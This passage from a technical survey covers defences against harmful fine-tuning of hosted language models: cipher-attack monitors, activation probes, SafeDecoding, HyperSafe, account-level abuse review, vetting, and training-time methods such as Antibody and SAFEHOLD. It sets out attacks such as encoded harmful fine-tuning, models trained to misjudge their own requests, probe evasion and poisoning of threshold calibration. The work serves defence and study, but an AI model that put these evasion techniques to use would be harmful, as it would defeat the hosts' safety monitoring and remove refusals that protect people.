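In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, Youstra and colleagues compared four monitors on this problem. Their benchmark, CIFR, uses versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, each fine-tuned on a different dataset. Some harmless versions were trained on general questions and instructions, protein science, or a stronger model's answers. Another 57 were each trained on a single exam subject. The seven harmful versions each learned to answer harmful requests in a different encoding. Youstra and colleagues dropped two other encodings because the model could not learn to produce harmful answers in them.

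They tested the harmless versions on prompts for their intended use and on openly harmful requests, and the harmful versions on encoded harmful requests. The four monitors were:

- OpenAI's moderation classifier.
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, a frontier model that the customer has not trained, with instructions to look for harmful and encoded content.
- The fine-tuned model itself, with similar instructions.
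- A probe that reads the fine-tuned model's activations.

The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the datasets in each group. The "familiar" encodings are those in the probe's training data.

| Monitor | Harmless models | Familiar encodings | New encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation classifier | 0.659–0.998 | 0.000 | 0.000–0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.830–0.997 | 0.458–1.000 | 0.807–1.000 |
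| Fine-tuned model judging itself | 0.860–0.999 | 0.874–0.999 | 0.885–0.997 |
| Probe | 0.996–1.000 | 1.000 | 0.968–0.995 |

The moderation classifier missed almost every encoded request. Claude Sonnet caught all the requests in five encodings but only 45.8 and 80.7 per cent in the other two, even though its instructions included a warning about encoded messages, with examples. A host that tested only the first five encodings would have wrongly concluded that Sonnet catches every encoded request.

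The fine-tuned model was a more consistent judge than Claude Sonnet, presumably because it had learned the encodings. But a host cannot trust it, because a customer who expects the host to ask the model whether a request is safe can train it to give the wrong answer. The harmful models in CIFR were not trained to do this, so their self-judgement scores show how well the check works against an attacker who has not anticipated it.

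A model can also misjudge its own replies when nobody has sabotaged it. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested a method in which a model reads its own reply and decides whether it is harmful. The check lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's score on a general test of following instructions from 6.38 to 1.31 out of 10, apparently because the model mistook many harmless replies for harmful ones. Vicuna-7B's score fell only from 6.70 to 6.48. A host that serves thousands of differently trained models would have to test how well each one judges its own replies.

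### Blending in a safer model's probabilities

Instead of blocking a request, the host can change how the model chooses its words. Xu and colleagues' own method, SafeDecoding, uses a second copy of the model with extra training in refusals. At each of the first two tokens of the reply, it combines the probabilities from the two models:

P(x) = p_model(x) + α [p_safe(x) − p_model(x)]

Here x is a possible next token, p_model is its probability under the model in service and p_safe is its probability under the safer copy. The method considers only tokens that rank highly in both models, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With α = 0 it uses only p_model, and with α = 1 only p_safe. Xu and colleagues used α = 3, which exaggerates the difference between the two models.

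Suppose a harmful request arrives and these are the invented probabilities for the first token:

| First token | Model in service | Safer copy | P(x) with α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 + 3 × (−0.1) = 0.3 |
| "I", as in "I can't help" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 |

"Sure" is more probable than the refusal under both models, but the refusal is more probable when the two are combined. After two tokens, the original model continues alone, which keeps the delay small. Generation took 3 per cent longer for Llama 2 and 7 per cent longer for Vicuna.

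Xu and colleagues tested SafeDecoding against six prompt attacks. Depending on the attack, 40 to 100 per cent of Vicuna's replies had no refusal phrase without SafeDecoding, and at most 9 per cent had none with it. Vicuna's score for following instructions barely changed, from 6.70 to 6.63, and Llama 2's fell from 6.38 to 6.07. The method mainly failed when a model started with a refusal and then answered anyway, which happened in 31 of 250 replies.

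These experiments did not cover models that customers had fine-tuned, for which the choice of safer copy would matter a great deal. The starting model, the obvious choice, differs from the fine-tuned model in everything the customer taught, not only in safety. Suppose a customer has trained the model to begin every answer with "Category". If that token has a probability of 0.95 in the fine-tuned model and 0.01 in the starting model, the formula gives 0.95 + 3 × (−0.94) = −1.87, so the host would suppress the format the customer paid for.

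The host could avoid this by following Xu and colleagues' method more closely. They made the safer copy by training the served model itself on refusals of 36 harmful requests. A hosting service would need one extra small adapter per customer. This method would be unlikely to stop encoded requests unless refusals learned in plain English carried over to the encoding.

Later methods change which models supply the guidance. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses a small safety-trained model to guide a large one, but both must use the same vocabulary. *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) presents SafeInfer, which adds a safety vector to the model's activations and then combines the token probabilities of several models. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) criticises methods that act during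 generation because they often add computation, make models less useful and transfer poorly between models. Poor transfer is a serious problem for a host whose customers keep creating new models.

### One probe for many fine-tuned models

The probe in CIFR is about as simple as a classifier can be. It takes the activations h at the last token of the prompt in layer 32 of the model, and computes

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

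where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The host chooses the value above which it blocks a request or sends it for review.

Youstra and colleagues fitted a single probe, with one w and one b, to pooled activations from four harmless and four harmful versions of Llama. They then applied it unchanged to models that were not used in its training. None of the encoded test requests had appeared in training in the same encoding.

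A probe trained only on plain-text requests did poorly on new encodings. Adding one family of encodings to the training data improved it greatly, and each further family helped a little more. However, the probe did not always do better on families in its training data. Its lowest score, 0.968, was on a new encoding from one of those families, while it scored 0.995 on an encoding from a new family.

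The probe probably transfers because all these models begin with the same weights. A customer's fine-tuning job changes those weights only somewhat, so a pattern of activations that indicates harm in one version is likely to indicate it in another. Pooling makes transfer more likely, because a pattern peculiar to one model or encoding will not help the probe with the rest. The model also has to decode a request before it can answer, and the decoded meaning may produce similar activations whatever the encoding.

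Other experiments support part of this explanation. Cao and colleagues' probes also worked unchanged on fine-tuned models, though the requests were in plain text. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that probes on the later layers of three coding models could still separate harmful from harmless requests after harmful fine-tuning, with an AUROC above 0.97, even though the models overwhelmingly complied. That experiment used a new probe for each model, so it shows that the information is still present after fine-tuning but not that a single probe would work on every model.

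CIFR does not establish whether the probe detects harmful requests or encoded text of any kind. Youstra and colleagues did not define any harmless use for the harmful models, so all the encoded requests in the test were harmful, and a probe that detected any encoded text would have scored just as well. Such a probe would still stop this attack, but it might also block an honest customer with an unusual data format. The near-perfect results on protein data are mildly reassuring on this point.

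### Attackers who know about the probe

Youstra and colleagues did not test the probe against attackers who know about it and train the model to avoid it. Hiding from every possible probe looks difficult, because when the researchers removed the direction their probe used and trained a new probe on what remained, the new one worked almost as well. They could repeat this about 100 times with little loss, and the probes stayed better than chance until about the 300th. But an attacker only has to hide from the probe the host uses, and the researchers warn that any single probe may miss harm that shows up in other directions.

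Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested such an attacker, who knows the probe and its threshold and controls the weights of an updated model. The attacker targeted three categories of harm in turn and reduced detection in one of them, in three of five attempts. Two automatic checks for a damaged probe did not detect these attacks. Shire and Kim afterwards added a third check, which used labelled harmful prompts from all three categories and detected every successful attack.

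A customer who can only upload examples has much less control than this attacker, but one who uploads a finished adapter has about as much. A platform that serves adapters should therefore keep a set of labelled harmful prompts and run them through each new model.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot (2026)* describes another weakness, which attackers can exploit without any fine-tuning. Some defences act only when a prompt's activations look different from those of harmless prompts, so an attacker can evade them by writing prompts whose activations look harmless. The paper proposes probing the first few tokens of the reply, when the model has begun to comply. How well this worked on unfamiliar types of attack depended on which layer the probe read.

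### Resetting the threshold for each model

A probe can still rank prompts correctly while its threshold becomes useless. Suppose fine-tuning raises every prompt's score by the same amount. The harmful prompts still score higher than the harmless ones, so the AUROC does not change, but many harmless prompts now exceed the old threshold.

Shire and Kim measured this in 18 tests on pairs of public models, each with an earlier and a later version. They set the threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts in the earlier version and kept it for the later one. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, although the AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. For a support assistant that receives 100,000 harmless requests a day, that would mean about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. Most of these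 updates came from model developers, so the effect may differ in size for customers' fine-tuning jobs.

The host can correct this with little work by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moving the threshold until the monitor again flags 1 per cent of them. In the nine tests where Shire and Kim report this step in detail, it brought the false positive rate back to its target.

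But the host must choose those prompts itself. Suppose it uses 1,000 prompts and wants to flag the ten with the highest scores. If a malicious customer can add ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those ten will set the threshold, and almost nothing else will reach it. In Shire and Kim's experiments, the probe flagged at most 1.7 per cent of harmful requests after 1 per cent of the prompts were contaminated in this way. A host should therefore not take the prompts from the customer's training file or traffic without checking them.

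### A classifier generated for each model

Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026), in *HyperSafe*, go further and give every fine-tuned model its own classifier. The host runs 50 prompts from the customer's field through the model. At each layer l, it averages the activations h after the final token:

a_l = (1/50) Σᵢ h_l(xᵢ)

Together, these averages form a fingerprint of how the model processes the customer's task. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the weights of another network, turns the fingerprint into the weights θ of a small classifier:

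θ = G(a₁, …, a_L)

The classifier uses the fine-tuned model's activations to score each new prompt from 0 to 1. If the score reaches 0.5, the host sends a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual. Generating the classifier takes less than a minute on one graphics processor and requires no harmful examples at that point.

Aliev and colleagues first fine-tuned a starting model on many datasets and trained a classifier for each version, using about 7,000 harmful prompts and ordinary prompts from the same dataset. They then trained the hypernetwork to produce these classifiers from the fingerprints. This preparation is the computationally demanding part, and a host has to do it once for every starting model it offers.

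They tested HyperSafe on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B with 22 public datasets, including general instructions, mathematics, code and science questions. In each of three rounds, the hypernetwork learned from 18 datasets and faced models trained on the other four. That gave 12 unseen fine-tuned models for each starting model. These are the average harmful response rates on three sets of test prompts:

| Starting model | Test prompts | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With HyperSafe |
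|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | AdvBench | 0.2% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2-7B | AdvBench | 0.6% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 0.1% |

No model exceeded 0.7 per cent on any set. The harmful training prompts came from BeaverTails but were different from those in the test. The other two sets were new to the system.

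Average accuracy on the customers' tasks fell from 69.3 to 68.5 per cent for Llama and from 73.0 to 72.8 per cent for Qwen. Llama's losses were larger on two tasks, classifying news and following general instructions, at about 3.5 points each.

The method from *Safety at One Shot*, which repairs the weights with a single safety example, did much worse in the same tests. It lowered Llama's average accuracy from 69.3 to 54.0 per cent, whereas the paper reported losses of at most 0.3 points.

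Aliev and colleagues also compared HyperSafe with Meta's Llama Guard 4, a general text classifier with 12 billion parameters. Llama Guard missed 6.5 per cent of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, 6.7 per cent in HEx-PHI and 53.6 per cent in BeaverTails. But they do not report how often Llama Guard flags harmless prompts, so the comparison does not show which is better overall.

All the fine-tuned models in these tests learned from ordinary data. HyperSafe is therefore a promising safeguard against accidental damage, but nobody has shown that it works on a model that a customer deliberately trained to hide something. Such a customer would influence the classifier's input activations and perhaps the 50 prompts used for the fingerprint.

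### Delay, cost and false refusals

These safeguards vary widely in how much computation they add to each request. A probe adds almost none because it uses activations the host already computes. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe needs about 8,000 multiplications per prompt, while the model needs about 70 billion for a single token. Asking a frontier model to check each prompt can take more computation than answering it.

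| Safeguard | Added delay or cost | Effect on harmless use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier (Llama Guard 4) | A full pass through a 12-billion-parameter model | Not reported in the comparison with HyperSafe |
| Prompted frontier model | A call to a large model for every check | 83.0–99.7% accuracy on CIFR's harmless models |
| Self-judgement | 18–45% more time per token | Instruction score fell from 6.70 to 6.48 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 1.31 for Llama 2 |
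| SafeDecoding | 3–7% more time per token, plus a second model or adapter | Instruction score fell from 6.70 to 6.63 and from 6.38 to 6.07 |
| Probe | Negligible | 99.6–100% accuracy on CIFR's harmless models |
| HyperSafe | 3–4% more weights and under a minute of setup per model | Average task accuracy fell by 0.2–0.8 points |

The figures in the last column come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They are also weak evidence of how the methods handle the hardest harmless requests, those that sound dangerous, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses. HyperSafe's figure, for example, comes from ordinary tasks that rarely sound dangerous.

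When Aliev and colleagues removed the part of HyperSafe's training that penalises mistakes on safe prompts, average accuracy on four tasks fell from 61.6 to 48.9 per cent, because the classifier blocked too much. With ten fingerprint prompts instead of 50, it was 58.7 per cent.

A host could also push the model's activations towards refusal instead of blocking the prompt, but this is hard to calibrate. When Seth and colleagues pushed hard in the later layers of their credit-risk model, it became far worse at its task. After repairing the weights, they pushed more gently in earlier layers, which raised refusals of harmful requests from 93.5 to 97.5 per cent without reducing the quality of the model's decisions. But 83.3 per cent of the replies in the fair-lending test still contained biased reasons.

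As with pre-release audits, a host can check every request with a monitor that uses little compute and run a more compute-intensive monitor only on the requests that the first one flags.

### When customers can switch filters off

Customers may be able to change a filter's settings even if their fine-tuning cannot alter the filter. Every Microsoft customer can adjust the severity thresholds of the content filters. Turning the filters partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval, which is available only to customers who have a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible programme.

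There are good reasons to let customers turn off content filters. A company that moderates violent posts, for example, needs a model that can read and describe them. But fine-tuning may have weakened the model's refusals, so with the filters off, little may be left to stop a harmful reply. The company may not realise this if it tested the model with the filters on, because a blocked reply looks much like a safe one. It should repeat its safety tests after any change to the filters. A safety prompt in the system message may still help, but the customer controls that too.

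Detection can continue after a customer disables blocking. Microsoft, for example, can still label content by category and severity, and the customer could log those labels and investigate a sudden rise in severe ones. A host could also keep a probe running in the background, since it adds almost no delay and requires nothing from the customer.

### Reviewing an account's requests together

A monitor that judges each exchange separately can miss harm that is visible only across many exchanges. Someone can split a dangerous project into questions that each look like homework. One encoded prompt may look like a formatting error, but 500 prompts from one account in the same strange format are harder to explain that way. Such a monitor also never flags a request that scores just below its threshold, however often the request recurs.

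Counting flags across an account can make a mediocre monitor fairly strong. Suppose a monitor catches 60 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and the host reviews any account with ten or more flags in 200 requests. If errors are independent, an account that sends only harmless requests has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being reviewed, while an account with 20 harmful requests among its 200 has a more than 95 per cent chance.

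In practice, a monitor's errors are not independent, which makes the true figures worse. A monitor that mistakes one medical question for a harmful request will probably make the same mistake with the next, so a medical company could get ten flags in a morning. A reviewer therefore has to look at what the account was doing, and can use the number of flags only to decide which accounts to check first.

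Microsoft uses a system of this kind. Microsoft says its abuse monitoring considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's prompts and the model's replies, and how severe it is. If the system finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's exchanges. Language models review the sample by default, and authorised employees do so if necessary. Microsoft can then restrict or suspend the account.

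Some customers have approval to opt out of human review. Microsoft does not store these customers' prompts and replies for reviewers, though automated checks may continue. If those checks find severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to turn human review back on, and may limit access if the customer does not.

When one user of an honest company's product abuses it, suspending the company's whole account would punish the wrong party. Microsoft therefore offers customers a separate report that gives each end user an abuse score from 0 to 1, based on all of that user's requests and behaviour. Microsoft explains that the report depends on the customer sending a user identifier with each request. An honest company has a reason to send one, but a malicious customer can omit it or invent a new one each time. Only account-level monitoring, which Microsoft runs separately, can deal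 with that customer.

For a fine-tuned model, the host also has evidence it lacks for ordinary accounts. If it still has the training file, it can check whether the strange format in the requests also appears there. It can send the suspicious prompts to the starting model and see whether only the fine-tuned one answers. It can also repeat the pre-release audit using those prompts, which the original auditor did not have. If the repeated audit finds a hidden behaviour, the host can withdraw the model rather than just block one reply.

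Account review is slow, however, and some attackers need only one answer. An attacker can also spread requests over several accounts so that each has too few flags to attract attention. The host still needs to monitor individual requests for harm that it has to stop the first time.

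## Restricting who may fine-tune and what the interface reveals

The host can close an account when a review confirms abuse. It can also restrict access before any abuse occurs by checking who its customers are, limiting what they can train, keeping the finished models on its own servers and returning less information about each run. None of these measures requires control of the optimiser, and most work without reading the customer's data.

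### Vetting and terms of use

Vetting can keep out some malicious customers but does nothing about careless ones. A hospital would pass any identity check, and its harmless training data could still weaken a model's refusals. Vetting also makes bans more effective. Someone who can open a new account with another email address loses little when the host closes the first one, but a customer who had to prove a company's identity cannot easily open another.

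VentureBeat reported that Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning service, launched with a waitlist in October 2025. The company dropped the waitlist in December 2025 and let anyone sign up. Its terms rely on promises from customers rather than checks by the company. Customers confirm that they are not on a sanctions list or in an embargoed country, and they agree not to hide their identity.

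Thinking Machines has proposed stricter vetting for riskier models. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) suggests giving vetted defenders fine-tuning access to build tools for finding software flaws, and giving vetted safety researchers access to a model's internals. The company has not yet published its criteria for who qualifies.

Terms of use give the host a contractual right to act. Tinker's customers may not use the service for fraud, to promote violence, or for anything else the company considers harmful "in our sole discretion". The company can suspend a customer immediately for breaking these rules, or if the customer's use could be fraudulent or create legal liability. Customers must also cover the cost of claims arising from their fine-tuning. This gives the host some protection against the customers Huang and colleagues described, who want to get it into legal trouble, but little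 if the host cannot find the customer or the customer cannot pay.

The customer can also restrict access within its own organisation. Tinker lets a company divide its work into projects, limit training to the members of each project and keep an audit log, according to Thinking Machines Lab. These limits reduce the risk that an employee retrains a model without permission, and the log helps the company identify anyone who does.

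### Limits on settings, jobs and models

Restricting the training settings is not enough to prevent harmful fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, even though the number of epochs was the only setting they could change. A cap on the learning rate might still reduce accidental damage, since larger rates generally did more harm in their Llama-2 experiments. Customers whose tasks need a higher rate would lose some accuracy.

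A cap on the number of jobs limits how often an attacker can try again. At the 56.2 per cent detection rate of Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, an attacker whose account stays open needs an average of only 1 / (1 − 0.562) = 2.3 independent attempts to get a model past the agent. An honest customer comparing a few settings could easily run more jobs than that, so a cap tight enough to stop the attacker would also restrict ordinary work. Thinking Machines has no interest in a tight cap because it considers letting customers start a run of any size at any time a core requirement.

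The host can also choose which models to offer. A fine-tuned model that refuses nothing can still only help with tasks it can do, so withholding the most capable models limits the damage. The newest models listed in OpenAI's *Model optimization* are the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, a reasoning model, all from April 2025, so customers could never use the self-serve platform to retrain GPT-5.5 or GPT-6.

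### Keeping models on the host's servers

A host that keeps the weights can withdraw a fine-tuned model at any time. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o fine-tuning, Peng, Allard and Heidel wrote that the company continuously runs automated safety tests on fine-tuned models. The weights don't change between tests, so repeating the tests helps mainly when OpenAI has added new prompts or learned of a new kind of attack.

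Withdrawing access may stop an honest customer's product from working. Thinking Machines promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension. If the agreement ends, the company tries to keep the customer's data and trained weights available for download for 30 days, unless it ended the agreement because the customer broke the rules.

A malicious customer can avoid the effects of withdrawal by downloading the weights first. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains how to export a trained model from Tinker, merge it into a standalone model or turn it into an adapter, and upload either to Hugging Face. The download links expire, but customers keep any copies they have already downloaded. Customers can also publish a checkpoint for other Tinker users to load. This could spread a model with weakened refusals, although the company can still suspend accounts that use it on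 the platform.

Blocking downloads would achieve little for most of Tinker's models, because their original weights are already public and an attacker could train them elsewhere. It matters much more when the starting model is closed. On 5 November 2026, Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a model that customers could fine-tune on Tinker immediately but not yet download. The company planned to release the weights the following week, after external safety testing, and to allow downloads of fine-tuned versions at the same time. If the testers had found a serious problem before the release, the company could have withdrawn the model and every version its customers had trained, which it cannot do once the weights are public.

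### OpenAI's closure

OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning in stages. OpenAI gives this timetable:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer create jobs |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer create jobs |
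| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions |

Customers who fine-tune GPT-4.1 in the first days of January will therefore have little more than a week to use the resulting model, unless they can arrange dedicated capacity, which OpenAI says may be possible in some cases. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer with models based on GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent training them had been wasted.

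OpenAI says it is ending self-serve fine-tuning because fewer customers need it. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which the company told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and that prompting is now cheaper and faster.

The timetable is a poor substitute for vetting because access depends on how recently a customer used the service. A malicious customer who regularly uses a fine-tuned model could keep training after July, while a hospital that had never fine-tuned a model could not start. Existing fine-tuned models also keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so they still need monitoring.

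### Tinker and the information it returns

Thinking Machines has moved in the opposite direction. Tinker launched with 14 text-only models and has since added more than 20. Its current models range from 4 billion to a trillion parameters. Customers write their own training loops and loss functions. VentureBeat quotes Tyler Griggs, a doctoral student at Berkeley, who liked this freedom because many reinforcement fine-tuning services "don't let you replace training logic".

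Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how the customer and the host share the calculation. Suppose the loss function will score n tokens in the customer's examples.

1. The customer's computer sends the examples to the host.
2. The host runs the model and returns the log-probability ℓᵢ of each token.
3. The customer's computer calculates the loss L from these numbers. It also calculates gᵢ = ∂L/∂ℓᵢ, which measures how much the loss would change if ℓᵢ changed slightly.
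4. The host receives the values of gᵢ, treats them as constants, and computes the gradient of a simpler loss, S(θ) = Σᵢ gᵢ ℓᵢ(θ).

By the chain rule, S has the same gradient as the customer's own loss at the current weights θ:

∇L = Σᵢ (∂L/∂ℓᵢ) ∇ℓᵢ = Σᵢ gᵢ ∇ℓᵢ = ∇S

The loss function stays on the customer's computer, so a defence that rewrites it does not fit this service. Fireworks AI's similar interface uses Tinker's software kit.

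The host can still tell from the sign of gᵢ whether training will make a token more or less likely. Because training reduces the loss, a negative gᵢ makes the token more likely and a positive gᵢ makes it less likely. Suppose a customer sends a harmful request with two replies, one that complies and one that refuses, and every token within a reply has the same gᵢ.

| Customer's aim | gᵢ for the reply that complies | gᵢ for the refusal |
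|---|---|---|
| Strengthen refusals | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Weaken refusals | −0.4 | 0.4 |

A filter that reads only the text could not tell the two customers apart, but a host that also checked the signs could. This would reduce the false alarms that custom losses cause in data screening. Checking the signs would not help with a disguised dataset, because the host must still recognise the harmful reply.

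Detailed feedback from training can help an adversary, so a host has a reason to return less of it. But honest customers would lose the loss curves they use to notice a faulty data file early, to see whether the model has started memorising its examples, and to choose the best checkpoint. On Tinker and Fireworks AI, they could also no longer use custom losses, because the customer's computer needs the log-probabilities to calculate gᵢ. A host that wants to withhold this information has to limit customers to a fixed set of training methods.

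### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Despite OpenAI's closure, other companies still offer fine-tuning of closed models, including OpenAI's. Microsoft's fine-tuning guide still lists GPT-4.1. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google offered managed fine-tuning of its Gemini models through Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI, and that Amazon offered it for Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock. The Claude model listed in Amazon's guide is Claude 3 Haiku, which is older and smaller.

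These hosts limit who can see customer data but do not rule out human review. AWS does not let the models' developers see prompts and replies. Microsoft's staff may read samples when they suspect abuse. Thinking Machines may also review customer content but promises not to train its own models on it.

Terms of use on these platforms can serve commercial aims as well as safety. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* bars customers from using Anthropic's models to train competing ones. The same terms make customers, including businesses that fine-tune Claude, responsible for checking whether the outputs suit their purpose.

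### Where customers go when a service closes

Some of OpenAI's customers will follow the company's suggestion and write better prompts for a newer model. This is the safest outcome because it leaves the weights, and therefore the safety training, unchanged. But OpenAI's guide recommends fine-tuning for customers who have more examples than fit in a single request, or who want a small, cheap model to do one task well.

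Those customers can move to another host or train an open-weight model on their own machines. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports growing demand for open-weight models that companies can customise with their own data and run on infrastructure they control. Some customers have little choice, because Tinker's standard terms forbid uploading legally protected health or financial information. A hospital that wants to train on patient records therefore needs a special agreement or its own machines.

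Closing a service can therefore reduce or increase the number of unsafe models. In an invented example, 1,000 honest customers fine-tune with a host, and this weakens refusals in 60 per cent of their models, about the same share as in Cao and colleagues' experiments. The host finds and repairs a share c of the 600 weakened models. It then closes the service. Of the customers, 700 switch to prompting, 200 go to another host that is equally good at repairs, and 100 train models on their own machines and never test them.

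| Share of weakened models the host repairs | Unsafe models if the service stays open | Unsafe models if it closes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 300 | 120 |
| 87.5% | 75 | 75 |
| 95% | 30 | 66 |

In general, if a share s of customers moves to another host and a share o trains alone, closing the service reduces the number of unsafe models only when

(1 − c)(1 − s) > o

The safety case for closing access to fine-tuning weakens as the host's safeguards improve. For the same reason, a hosted service for open-weight models is preferable to leaving customers to train alone, provided the host actually tests and monitors. Thinking Machines similarly argues that a provider of hosted fine-tuning can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access.

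Few malicious customers would take the safest option, prompting a newer model, because better prompts can't replace a model with its refusals removed. Closing the service does deny them access to a closed model, which matters if that model is more capable than anything they can download. GPT-4.1 is now more than a year and a half old, so a determined attacker probably loses little by switching to a recent open-weight model. An unskilled attacker may lose more, because training a large model alone takes hardware and some expertise, though a service like Tinker supplies the hardware to anyone who signs up.

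Usage rules still apply to downloaded weights, but they are hard to enforce. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers both the company's original models and modified versions. It forbids users to remove safeguards to produce prohibited content, such as help with biological weapons. On Tinker, the company can suspend someone who breaks this rule. If the offender has downloaded the weights, the company has to identify that person and then probably go to court. The weights can also circulate without the policy attached. The operator of an independent copy of *Inkling*, the company's first model, distributes it on Hugging Face under a standard open-source licence with no added rules about acceptable use.

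## How much protection is lost without control of training

A host that controls the training run can change what the model learns from each example, which none of the safeguards in the previous sections does. Without this control, the most protection is lost when a customer's file is full of plainly harmful records, but a host that reads the file can reject it. The loss seems small for accidental damage, and hardly anyone has measured it for data that a customer has deliberately disguised.

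### Three defences that change the training run

Antibody, from March 2026, weakens the influence of harmful records. For each record in a batch, the host compares how likely the model finds the customer's reply yᵢ with how likely it finds a stock refusal y_r:

rᵢ = log [p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / p(y_r | xᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is the request. The record's weight in the update is

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/τ)

where τ controls how sharply the weights differ. A safety-trained model usually finds a refusal more likely than a harmful answer, so harmful records get low scores. With τ = 1 and two records that score 2 and −2, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02.

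Antibody also hardens the starting model before any customer uses it. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and 20 per cent harmful data, the harmful response rate with Antibody averaged 7.0 per cent across four tasks, compared with 33.6 per cent without a defence. But it was 24.2 per cent on general instruction following.

One of these experiments, on school mathematics, separates the effect of hardening from that of controlling the run. With no defence, the harmful response rate was 23.9 per cent. Hardening alone reduced it to 13.0 per cent, and weighting the records reduced it to 4.4 per cent. A second kind of hardening, designed to keep the weights accurate, reduced it to 1.2 per cent. A developer who could harden the model but not change the customer's job would have kept about half of the total reduction. The share may be somewhat higher, because the experiment did not test both kinds of hardening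 without the weights.

SAFEHOLD, from November 2026, anchors the model's refusals while it trains. The host prepares eight harmful prompts and one standard refusal, then adds two terms to the loss at every update:

L = L_customer + 0.6 L_anchor + 1.0 L_refusal

L_anchor measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply have moved from the starting model's. L_refusal is the ordinary training loss on the whole refusal. The method needs both because a model can begin to refuse and then comply. One harmfully fine-tuned model assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to a refusal-style opening on 32 requests, but 22 of the replies went on to give harmful content.

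*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* describes tests of SAFEHOLD on five models that can write code, each trained on 300 harmful examples and nothing else. On average, the models gave harmful responses to 95.1 per cent of requests for malicious code without a defence and 23.1 per cent with SAFEHOLD. The average before this training was 52.0 per cent, so the defended models gave fewer harmful responses after training than before it.

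Some of this benefit may not require control of the training run. With L_refusal alone, the rate was 43.3 per cent. That term has much the same effect as adding refusals to the training file. In each update, the eight refusals together count as much as the customer's example. A host that can only edit the file might therefore get a good part of the protection by adding enough refusals, although the researchers did not test this. L_anchor requires control of the loss, and adding it lowered the rate by another 20 points.

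The third approach is to freeze the layers that seem to matter for safety. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (October 2026), researchers took harmfully fine-tuned models and replaced the activations of one layer at a time with those of the starting model. This had little effect below a certain depth, but restored refusals from that depth upwards. They then froze every layer up to that depth (18 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B) and repeated the training.

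The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused after training on 100 examples. The ranges cover three random seeds, and the starting model refused 0.92 to 0.96 of the requests. The last column shows the share refused after a repair that deletes the four largest components of the finished weight change, without changing the training run. Its range covers all nine repaired models.

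| Harmful share of the data | No defence | Layers frozen during training | Repair after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00–0.10 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 15% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.98–1.00 |
| 35% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.98–1.00 |

Freezing fails because the model can learn to comply through the layers that are still free. With 100 harmful examples, the depth at which putting in the starting model's activations restored refusals moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Even the good result at 5 per cent may hold only for small files, because the file tested had 100 examples and only five were harmful. When the researchers trained on harmful examples alone, freezing worked with ten but had failed by 25. A file of 1,000 records with the same 5 per cent share would contain 50 harmful ones.

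The repair did better than freezing at all three shares of harmful data, so a defence that changes the training run is not always stronger than one that doesn't. But it is unclear how much of the benefit of fine-tuning the customer loses to the repair. When the researchers deleted only as many components as each model needed, the models kept 98 per cent of their improvement at predicting reference answers, but only 28 per cent of their improvement in how closely their own answers matched the wording of the references.

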